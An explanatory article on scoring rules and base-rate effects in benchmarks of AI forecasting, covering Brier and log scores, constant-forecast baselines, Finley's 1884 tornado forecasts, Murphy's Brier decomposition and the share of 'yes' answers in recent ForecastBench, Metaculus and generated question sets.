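# Scoring rules and base-rate exploits in benchmarks of AI forecasting

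## What is a forecasting question set, and what makes a score honest?

A forecasting benchmark tests how well an AI system can put probabilities on future events. The organisers collect some hundreds of questions, gather a probability for each one from every forecaster, wait until the answers are known, and compute a score from the probabilities and answers. Most of the forecasters are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, either on their own or inside a program (a "bot") that searches the news first. A large part of the appeal is that no model can have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them when the forecasts come in. The forecasters' ranking depends on the scoring formula and the mix of questions, both of which the organisers choose.

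### Questions and where they come from

A binary question resolves "yes" or "no" by a stated date and under a stated rule. For example, the forecasting website Metaculus asked bots in an early 2026 tournament whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. It was, so the question resolved yes. For scoring, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. A set's base rate is the share of its questions that resolve yes. Some questions never resolve, because a data source is no longer available or the wording turns out to be ambiguous, and the organisers annul them. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in that tournament. Numeric and multiple-choice questions made up 44% of the tournament, but the arguments about scoring are easiest to follow with binary questions.

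Writing good questions by hand is slow, so benchmark designers automate it. The easiest way is to take existing questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. These platforms host large numbers of questions, each with a running probability from the crowd, often a market price. Questions from these platforms are called market questions. A typical example, from Manifold, is "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" For *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the heavily traded market questions, because these tend to be of higher quality.

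A program generates each dataset question from a template instead. It takes a data series that someone else maintains, such as the monthly count of protests in Niger from the conflict database ACLED, and fills in the template to ask whether the count will rise by at least 10% by the resolution date. Changing the country or type of unrest produces another question. Resolving a question takes one lookup. The drawback is that many of the questions are alike. Of the 4,375 dataset questions in the bank that Karger and colleagues first assembled, 3,220 came from ACLED, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found only a few basic templates behind them. Karger and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing equally from each source when they sampled.

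More recently, researchers have had language models write the questions from news. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started from 2,500 "seeds", mostly news articles, plus some notes on company revenue. A language model with web search read each seed and proposed one to seven rough questions, and a second model added exact resolution criteria. Other models then graded each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and only questions with top marks on all three were kept. After this grading and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained.

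Some months later, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and a model from Anthropic broke ties. They resolved 436 questions yes and 1,058 no, a base rate of about 29%, and annulled five. An expert then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes on each, and found two wrong answers and two questions that should have been annulled. That 4% error rate is decent for automated resolution, but it matters more than it seems to, for a reason explained below.

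It also matters when questions are written. Bosse and colleagues had theirs written before the events. Other researchers have generated questions from old news, and Paleka and colleagues object that news reports are heavily biased towards events that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance, and a forecaster that notices this can guess the answer.

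### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two public benchmarks supply much of the evidence on AI forecasting. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions every two weeks and updates its leaderboard nightly (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). It compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from that group.

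For FutureEval, Metaculus runs the major models on a fixed prompt across most of its open questions and also holds bot tournaments. These include a $50,000 tournament every four months and the two-week *MiniBench*, which uses automated questions and gains speed at some loss of quality. FutureEval scores forecasters relative to one another, using what Metaculus calls peer scores. In the summer 2026 season, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that this gap was well within the noise.

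### Getting an honest number out of a forecaster

A score serves two purposes that people often confuse. One is to elicit honest probabilities, so that a forecaster that thinks an event has a 17% chance gains nothing by answering 5%. The other is to rank forecasters. Human forecasters may be tempted to misreport what they believe, but with language models the temptation falls mostly on the developers, who can tune a system to whatever score the leaderboard uses. Developers do tune their systems. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) notes that most winning bot makers recalibrate the model's forecasts and cap them at a minimum and a maximum.

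The obvious scoring formula, which uses the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, can reward dishonest forecasts. Under this formula, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 on a yes and 0.2 on a no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies it to the question "Will I roll a 6 on this fair die?" The honest answer is one in six, about 17%. Over the six possible rolls, that answer scores 0.83 five times and 0.17 once, an average of 0.72. An answer of 5% scores 0.95 five times and 0.05 once, an average of 0.80.

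A forecaster can score even higher by lying more and giving a six a 0% chance instead of 5%, which earns an average of 0.83. If *p* is the true probability and *f* is the forecast, the expected score is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). This is a straight line in *f*, so the best forecast is 0% when the true probability is below 50% and 100% when it is above. A forecaster that maximizes its expected score therefore reveals only which side of 50% it thinks the probability is on. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds reach the same result for the distance between forecast and outcome in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

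A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes the outcome comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. People who write about forecasting often say "proper" when they mean "strictly proper."

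### The Brier score and the log score

Nearly every AI forecasting benchmark uses one of two strictly proper rules, or something derived from one of them. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer, so lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

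Log score = *o* ln *f* + (1 − *o*) ln(1 − *f*)

Only one of the two terms counts, because the other is multiplied by zero. Values are negative or 0, and closer to 0 is better.

If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the log score is ln 0.8 = −0.22. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.8² = 0.64 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. The Brier score can't be worse than 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster that gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, and so does any average that includes that score. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

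That the Brier score rewards honesty takes two lines to show. A yes comes with probability *p* and costs (1 − *f*)²; a no comes with probability 1 − *p* and costs *f*². So:

Expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *f*² − 2*pf* + *p*

= (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *f* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely, answering either 90% to look bold or 70% out of caution adds 0.01 to its expected score. The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the uncertainty in the event itself. For the log score, the slope of the expected value is *p*/*f* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which is zero only at *f* = *p*.

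Here is the die again, with average scores for three answers under four rules:

| Forecast of a six | Probability given to outcome (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to 0 is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 | 83% |
| 17% | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 | 83% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 | 83% |

(Metaculus gives −0.51 for the last log score because its table lists ln 0.7 as −0.37 instead of −0.36.) The honest forecast of 17% gets the best score under the Brier and log rules, but not under the naive rule.

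The first of two catches is that *p* is the probability that the question *resolves* yes, which is not quite the probability that the event happens. Suppose the resolver flips 2% of answers, roughly the rate at which Bosse and colleagues' system got a yes or no wrong. An event with a 1% chance then resolves yes about 3% of the time, so 3% is the forecast with the best expected score. Paleka and colleagues make this point about the log score, where a less extreme forecast can score better than the true probability. Some of the capping that bot makers do may therefore be a sensible response to errors in answer keys.

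The other problem is that ForecastBench's headline number, the Brier Index, is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues introduced it because few people can make sense of squared probabilities. It is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, expressed as a percentage. They call it strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score does. A reader rightly objected in the comments. Taking the square root changes which forecast has the best *expected* score, and on a single question the index reduces to the naive rule that failed on the die. This hardly matters in practice, because over hundreds of mostly independent questions luck moves the average too little to leave much to exploit, and the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

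### Accuracy and calibration

Papers on AI forecasting also use two other measures. One is accuracy, which counts any forecast of 50% or more as a "yes" and anything lower as a "no", and reports the share that were right. It ignores how confident a forecast is, so 51% and 99% score the same. In the last column of the table, all three answers about the die score 83% because they all fall on the "no" side, and a forecast of 49% or 0% would score the same. Giving an honest probability never lowers a forecaster's expected accuracy, but a dishonest one can do just as well, so the rule is not strictly proper. Paleka and colleagues would keep accuracy as a sanity check but never use it as the main measure on binary questions.

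Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. If about 70% of the questions to which a forecaster gave about 70% resolved yes, and the same holds at other levels, the forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration is a good property but useless as a target on its own. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Its calibration is worse, because one in five of its 10% group became pope and none of its 0.5% group did. Yet its forecasts are plainly more useful, and it does better on both proper scores, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the flat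 1% forecast and an average log score of −0.032 against −0.056.

### Honest is not the same as ranked fairly

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, but the best forecaster won't necessarily finish first. Two strictly proper rules can also rank the same forecasts differently. Of the two wrong answers in the die table, 5% gets the better expected Brier score and 30% gets the better expected log score.

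Prizes for first place make things worse, because forecasters then aim to beat everyone else, and a good average score may not achieve that. If 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds, an honest forecaster answers 50% to each and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler who treats the election as settled scores either 0 or 1, which is twice as bad on average but still beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring answers to maximise the chance of winning.

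No forecaster can reduce the term *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster that states the exact probability for each of 100 coin tosses has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Another that answers 10% for each of 100 events with a 5% chance has a better expected score, 0.05, even though its forecasts are double the true probability.

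## What does a forecaster earn by giving every question the same low probability?

When most answers are "no", a forecaster can score well without reading the questions by giving every one the same low probability, say 10%. This constant forecast works because the unavoidable part of the Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate. That term shrinks as events get rarer, so ignorance about rare events is penalized only slightly. How well a constant forecast scores depends on the base rate and the scoring rule.

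### The arithmetic of a constant forecast

Take a question set with base rate *b* and a forecaster that answers *f* every time. The earlier formula for a single uncertain event carries over, with the base rate in place of the event's probability:

Average Brier score = *b*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *b*)*f*²

= (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

The best constant forecast is therefore the base rate, which scores *b*(1 − *b*). Here are three constant strategies on sets with different base rates. The log scores for "always 0%" assume that the organisers raise the forecast to Metaculus's minimum of 0.1%.

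| Score | Strategy | 50% yes | 30% yes | 10% yes | 5% yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Always 50% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| | Always the base rate | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| | Always 0% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | Always the base rate | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.0475 |
| | Always 0% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
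| Log score (closer to 0 is better) | Always 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| | Always the base rate | −0.693 | −0.611 | −0.325 | −0.199 |
| | Always 0% | −3.454 | −2.073 | −0.692 | −0.346 |

Accuracy is the worst metric here. At a base rate of 5%, a forecaster that always answers 50% is right 5% of the time, because a forecast of exactly 50% counts as a "yes". If it always answered 49%, its accuracy would be 95%.

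Unlike accuracy, the Brier score distinguishes "always 0%" from "always the base rate", but only slightly. If the base rate is *b*, always answering 0% scores *b*² worse. At a base rate of 5%, that means 0.05 instead of 0.0475. Under the log score, which penalizes false certainty much more heavily, "always 0%" does about as badly as "always 50%" when 10% of the answers are yes.

A forecaster doesn't know the base rate in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. Missing it by five percentage points adds 0.0025 to the Brier score. If 5% of the questions resolve yes, any constant forecast between 0% and 10% scores at least as well as always answering 0%. A developer who has seen the results of earlier rounds can guess the base rate with an error of less than five points.

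Suppose half the questions in a set resolve yes, and a forecaster with real knowledge of them gives 80% to one group and 20% to the other. If those probabilities are calibrated, its Brier score is 0.16. A forecaster that answers 10% to every question, on a set where 10% resolve yes, gets a better score of 0.09.

Even on the same questions, an informed forecaster can score worse than the constant forecast. Suppose that on the set with 5% yes answers, a cautious forecaster gives 60% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that doesn't. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its Brier score is 0.067, against 0.0475 for the constant, and its log score is also worse, at −0.299 against −0.199. Of the three measures in the table, only accuracy puts it ahead. The proper scores are working correctly here, because the 25% forecasts were far too high. On a skewed set, a forecaster can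 therefore lose more by hedging than it gains by telling the events apart.

Some scales make the constant look better still. Metaculus publishes a Baseline score, which rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. For a binary question, with *p* as the probability given to what actually happened, it is:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1)

Under Metaculus's Baseline score, a forecast of 10% earns about +85 if the question resolves no and −232 if it resolves yes. If 10% of the questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 10% to all of them averages 0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 232, or about +53. If 5% resolve yes, a constant forecast of 5% averages +71. Metaculus describes any positive score as better than chance, which is true if chance means a 50% forecast. The average Baseline score on the site was +13 across all binary questions resolved by November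 2023. The comparison is loose because those questions had varying base rates and Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. Still, readers need to know how many of the questions resolved yes before they can treat +53 as a sign of skill.

### Finley's tornadoes

The problem is much older than AI forecasting. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, Finley stated whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He published the results that July and reported that more than 95% of the forecasts had been right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the counts:

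| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 + 2,680) out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal with *Finley's Tornado Predictions*. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time.

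When Finley forecast a tornado, he was right 28 times and wrong 72 times. Always forecasting "no" would have been wrong in those 28 cases and right in the other 72. Both approaches miss another 23 tornadoes, so Finley made 95 errors and the constant forecast would have made 51. Gilbert said the "serious fallacy" was treating forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of no tornado as equally difficult, when tornadoes were very rare.

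Gilbert proposed a replacement that ignores the 2,680 easy successes. It starts from the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, of which 28 were hits. Random warnings at the same rate would have produced about 1.8 hits (100 × 51 / 2,803), so Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both 28 and 123 and got a score of 26.2/121.2, or 0.216.

The logician Charles Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28 of 51, and subtracted the share of quiet periods with a false alarm, 72 of 2,752, to get 0.523. Peirce's measure and the earlier one both give exactly zero to someone who always says "no tornado", and they are forerunners of the skill scores that forecasters use now. Their scores for Finley's forecasts differ by more than a factor of two. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle replied with a third measure, which gave Finley 0.142.

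Finley's tornado warnings carried real information, although most were false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that 72% of the warnings were false alarms. A tornado followed the other 28%, compared with less than 1% of the all-clears and 1.8% of all periods. A tornado was therefore about 15 times as likely after a warning as in an average period, but Finley could express that higher risk only as "yes" or "no".

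### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to separate that kind of information from the errors in stating it. His method groups together all the questions that received the same forecast. Let group *k* contain *n*ₖ of the *N* questions, let *f*ₖ be the forecast they received, and let *b*ₖ be the share of them that resolved yes. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, writes the result as:

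Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *b*ₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*b*ₖ − *b*)²

Uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*)

Reliability measures calibration, but a higher number means worse calibration, so *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) suggests calling it "miscalibration". Resolution measures how far the forecaster has sorted the questions into groups with different rates of yes, and a higher number is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. The paper describes it as the score of a "base rate judge", a forecaster whose constant forecast is the base rate.

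Siegert shows that the other two terms, reliability and resolution, are also differences between scores. Reliability is the improvement from replacing each forecast with the rate at which the questions in its group actually resolved yes. Resolution is how much better these corrected forecasts score than the constant forecast.

The split works on Finley's forecasts if "tornado" counts as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%. (Rounding puts some rows out by 0.0001.)

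| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.0179 | 0.0182 |
| Always the base rate, 1.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |
| Finley, as 100% or 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0339 |
| Finley, restated as 28% or 0.9% | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0179 | 0.0153 |

The base-rate constant has perfect reliability and no resolution. Its score looks good because the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often tornadoes occur, is small. Finley's own forecasts have some resolution, but their overconfidence worsens the score about seven times as much as the resolution improves it. The last row replaces his forecasts with the rates at which tornadoes followed them, 28% after "tornado" and 0.9% after "no tornado". Those rates were known only in hindsight, but they show that his warnings contained enough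 information to beat both constants. The accuracy of these revised forecasts is the same as that of always saying "no tornado", because 28% and 0.9% both count as "no".

The split also explains why a base-rate forecaster can look better than it is when judged on calibration alone. In the conclave that Paleka and colleagues imagine, uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The flat 1% forecast has zero reliability error and zero resolution. The better-informed forecaster, with 10% on each of five front-runners, has a reliability error of 0.0005 and a resolution of 0.0019, so it gets the better Brier score. It would look worse on a calibration chart, which would show only the reliability error.

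That error was also unavoidable. Only one pope is elected, so the share of the five front-runners that resolves yes is either 0% or 20%. It can't be 10%, even if 10% was the right probability for each of them. The flat forecast matches the share that resolves yes whoever wins. A forecaster that makes fewer distinctions is therefore less likely to look badly calibrated.

On a leaderboard, the uncertainty term is worth checking before any model's score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies Murphy's split to six language models on questions from Polymarket. On the later questions, a constant forecast at the base rate scores 0.216, and four Claude models score between 0.183 and 0.192. A score of 0.19 on its own therefore reflects the questions more than the model. Li and colleagues also warn that a model's Brier score can differ between subjects even when its calibration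 does not.

### One rate for each kind of question

A constant forecast can be detected because its resolution is zero. This test does not detect a slightly better strategy, in which the forecaster identifies the kind of question and answers with the base rate for that kind, but still learns nothing about the particular question.

Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, half about coin tosses and half about rare events with a 5% chance. The overall base rate is 27.5%, and a forecaster that gives every question that probability scores 0.199. A forecaster that answers 50% for the coin tosses and 5% for the rare events scores 0.149. Its resolution under Murphy's decomposition is 0.051, which requires only telling the two kinds of question apart.

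Paleka and colleagues instead use the set to show where a Brier score can improve. If the forecaster learns to foresee every rare event perfectly, its score falls from 0.149 to 0.125. If it still cannot tell which rare events will happen but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, its score falls to about 0.10. Perfect knowledge of the rare half lowers the score less than moderate knowledge of the other half, because forecasting the base rate already gives a low Brier score on rare events.

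Resolution can even come from how questions are worded. Merkle and Hartman point out that calibration and discrimination (their word for resolution) depend on which outcome carries which label, and that the labels are arbitrary when a set mixes topics. Take a set with 10% yes answers and reverse half the questions, so that "Will the minister resign?" becomes "Will the minister stay?" The base rate is now 50%, and the best constant forecast scores 0.25 instead of 0.09. But a forecaster that answers 10% to questions about change and 90% to questions about things staying the same still scores 0.09. Murphy's split now gives it a resolution of 0.16, up from zero, although it still assigns every change a 10% probability.

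ForecastBench's dataset questions suit this strategy well, because they come from templates. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated one rate for each kind:

| Kind of question | Share that resolved yes |
|---|---|
| Will conflict events in a country exceed ten times their usual level? | 0% |
| Will conflict events in a country rise at all above their usual level? | 23% |
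| Will a vaccine for a given disease exist by the date? | 0% |
| Will a chess player's Elo rating rise by at least 1%? | 1% |
| Will a chess player's ranking be as high or higher? | 68% |
| Will a swimmer still hold a given world record? | 99% |
| Will an economic series from the FRED database rise? | 42% |
| Will a share price rise? | 58% |
| Will a French weather station be warmer than on the forecast date? | 56% |

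One of the tenfold questions asks about deaths from political violence in Finland, and a forecaster can answer 0% without any news from the country. The trick also works with "yes" answers. The swimming questions ask whether a world record will still stand, and "yes" is the safe answer because world records rarely fall within a few months.

Kevin Murphy tested these nine numbers on 200 dataset questions from late 2025, most of which resolved on several dates. He scored them on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Always answering 35%, the overall base rate, would score about 52. The nine rates scored 58.3. Murphy's full system is a search agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that keeps a written record of its evidence and runs five times on each question. It scored 62.7, so the nine rates achieved about two thirds of its improvement over always answering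 50%.

The nine rates help mainly on 55 of the 200 questions. These were of the four kinds with rates of 0%, 1% or 99%, and all of them resolved as expected, so they added almost nothing to the Brier score. The index of 58.3 corresponds to an average Brier score of 0.174, so the other 145 questions must have averaged about 0.24, hardly better than answering 50% to each. If the agent also scored near zero on the easy 55, it averaged about 0.19 on the rest. That is a real advantage over the nine rates, but including the easy questions makes it look smaller in the overall score.

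Not all of this is cheating. Asking how often similar events happen is a sensible way to begin any forecast, and Kevin Murphy describes the nine rates as roughly what a system that learned from earlier rounds would soon arrive at. The objection is to what people infer from the score. Someone who asks this forecaster whether protests will increase in Sri Lanka gets 23%, and would get the same answer for any other country.

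A forecaster may also benefit from a skewed question set by accident. Kevin Murphy cites 2024 work by Pratt and colleagues on PaLM 2, an older Google language model. They attributed the model's apparent accuracy to a bias towards "no" that happened to match the questions' low base rates.

There is no sharp line between a base rate and a proper forecast, because a base rate can always be computed for a narrower kind of question. For the weather stations, Kevin Murphy replaces the single rate of 56% with a separate rate for each question. A short program looks up about 14 years of temperatures at the station, takes the days within ten calendar days of the target date, and counts how many were warmer than the forecast date. It forecasts that share, with a small correction for sample size. The program uses no language model and scores 59.1 on the Brier Index for these questions. Cassi, a search-based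 AI system near the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard in April 2026, scored 51.0 on them. Siegert recommends this sort of comparison in general, because the plain average is often too weak a reference where the data have seasons or trends, and beating it makes a forecaster look more skilful than it is.

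## Why do automated question sets lean towards "no", and do AI forecasters beat the base rate on them?

Most binary questions ask whether something will change, and most things don't change before the deadline. On recent question sets for AI forecasters, the share of "yes" answers ranges from about one in eight to a little over a third. Models that can search the news clearly beat the base rate on these sets, while those that see only the question beat it narrowly or not at all.

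### Deadlines, contests and thresholds

Benchmark questions very often ask whether an event will happen by a given date. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) used 100 ForecastBench questions from December 8, 2024, including "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?" and "Will Ukraine regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024?" With three weeks of the year left, both events were unlikely, and neither happened.

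Short deadlines make the skew worse. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely at any time, its chance of happening within three months is about 5%. Benchmark designers want answers soon, so they ask about short periods. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions around the start of October 2025 and told their system that every question had to resolve by the end of December.

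Questions about announced plans are especially likely to resolve "no". Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a big institution announces a plan, the answer to whether it will carry it out within three months is almost always "no", because governments and bodies like the EU take longer than that. One of their examples is whether Canada Post and its union would ratify collective agreements by a certain date.

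Some of the "no" answers may also be mistakes. One generated question asked whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list by the end of 2025. The Gemini agents that looked up the answer wrongly answered "no" because they found no reports of this obscure event. But when an expert resolved 100 questions by hand, the check turned up one false "no" and one false "yes", so there is no sign that such errors explain much of the skew.

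Contests add many more "no" answers when a platform splits them into one question per contestant. With *k* contestants and one winner, the base rate is 1/*k*, and a constant forecast of 1/*k* gets a Brier score of (1/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*), which is 0.16 with five contestants and 0.0475 with 20. The forecaster needs to know only the number of contestants. Prediction markets routinely split questions this way. Kevin Murphy gives the example of a Polymarket question about what price Bitcoin would hit in May 2026, which traders bet on as a series of yes/no questions, from below $30,000 to above $150,000. In a normal month, the price reaches only a few of those levels.

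Templates skew toward "no" when they are about large changes. One ForecastBench question is whether deaths from political violence in Finland over 30 days will exceed ten times the sum of one and the usual monthly number. Adding one keeps the threshold above zero, but a country that normally has no such deaths then needs at least eleven in a month for a "yes". All 20 questions of this type in Kevin Murphy's sample resolved "no". So did all ten about whether a chess player's Elo rating would rise by 1%, which for a player rated 2,750 means gaining about 28 points in one to three months. Templates about whether a number, such as a share price, will be higher than it is today have long-run base rates much closer to one half.

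### Questions written from news reports

Writing questions from news reports after the events raises the base rate of "yes". Paleka and colleagues point out that newspapers report schools closing in Nevada but seldom report schools staying open in Washington. In a set that Dai, Teehan and Ren built from daily news, one question asked whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to several brands and 133,500 cases. The unusually exact number suggests the answer, which was "yes".

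Paleka and colleagues tested how much a forecaster could learn from such clues. They trained DeBERTa, a 2021 language model that is tiny by current standards, to answer yes/no questions from this set using only the wording. The test questions came from a later period than the training questions. They also balanced the answers, so that always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be right half the time. DeBERTa was right more than 80% of the time.

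Because of the balancing, the classifier can't have exploited the base rate. Paleka and colleagues believe it used shortcuts in the wording instead of forecasting. On questions with four possible answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, it reached up to 80% accuracy. When they generated new questions with a more recent model and better prompts, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than double the rate for guessing. The classifier scored only 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions.

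Dai and colleagues had tried to fix the bias by adding versions of questions altered to have the opposite answer. This evens out the "yes" and "no" answers, but Paleka and colleagues still thought that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, an estimate they admit is subjective. The classifier's score is better evidence, and it means that a set with a base rate of one half can still reward a forecaster that knows nothing about the events.

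Keeping only questions that have already resolved can also produce too many "yes" answers. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve in 2024 only if the answer is "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier test set had resolved early like this, so a forecaster that knew when the test took place could work out their answers.

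Bosse and colleagues also started mostly from news articles, but they asked about future events, and only 29% of their questions resolved "yes". The bias towards "yes" comes from writing or selecting questions with hindsight, and a benchmark that collects forecasts before the events mostly avoids it.

### How often recent question sets resolve "yes"

On ForecastBench, the base rate depends heavily on where a question comes from. Kevin Murphy counted the "yes" answers in samples from two rounds in late 2025:

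| Source | Questions | October 26 | November 9 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 126 | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| Manifold | 44 | 22% | 15% | 18% |
| Metaculus | 20 | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All market questions** | 200 | 14% | 11% | 12.5% |
| ACLED (conflict) | 40 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Wikipedia | 40 | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Yahoo Finance (share prices) | 40 | 20% | 45% | 32.5% |
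| FRED (economic data) | 40 | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| DBnomics (French weather) | 40 | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| **All dataset questions** | 200 | 44% | 41% | 42.5% |

The table counts each question once, although most dataset questions resolve on several dates. Across all 591 resolution dates for the dataset questions, the base rate was 35%.

The shares for single sources vary a lot between rounds, partly because the questions are not independent. Temperatures at the French weather stations rise and fall together (the average correlation between pairs is 0.93), so 20 questions about them are almost equivalent to one. Each question asks whether it will be warmer than on the forecast date, so one unusually cold forecast date can make nearly all of them resolve "yes", even though the long-run rate is 56%.

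The low rate for market questions may not be typical either. The sample includes only questions that had resolved by April 2026, about 100 of the 250 market questions in each round. Kevin Murphy later ran the same agent on a much larger set, with 23,150 resolved entries, and found that the market questions in the original sample were 6.5 points easier than usual on the Brier Index.

Many market questions are also nearly settled before anyone makes a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) found that half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A question priced at 97% is as easy as one priced at 3%, though it doesn't lower the base rate. If the prices in this half are accurate, a forecaster that repeats them gets an average Brier score of at most 0.0475 on those questions. Over 3,175 resolved market questions,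 the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.077.

The bot tournaments on Metaculus also lean towards "no". In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus asked bots 348 questions, some of them numeric or multiple-choice. Kevin Murphy took 113 binary questions from this tournament, most of them with one to eight weeks to run, and found that 25 (22%) had resolved "yes". Forecasting 22% on every question would therefore earn a Brier score of 0.172. Bosse and colleagues put the "yes" rate for all binary questions on Metaculus at about 30%, and forecasting 30% on each of those would score about 0.21.

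Here are the published Brier scores for four groups of questions, next to the score of a constant forecast at the base rate:

| Question set | Share "yes" | Constant at the base rate | AI forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions, late 2025 | 12.5% | 0.109 | 0.026 to 0.042 |
| ForecastBench dataset questions, late 2025 | 35% | 0.228 | 0.139 to 0.180 |
| Generated questions, Bosse and colleagues | 29% | 0.207 | 0.134 to 0.179 |
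| Polymarket questions since mid-2025, Li and colleagues | about 32% | 0.216 | 0.183 to 0.234 |

In the last column, AI forecasters score better on market questions, but part of the difference is that the constant forecast also does twice as well on them. The systems in the first row also had the market price, which scored 0.034 by itself.

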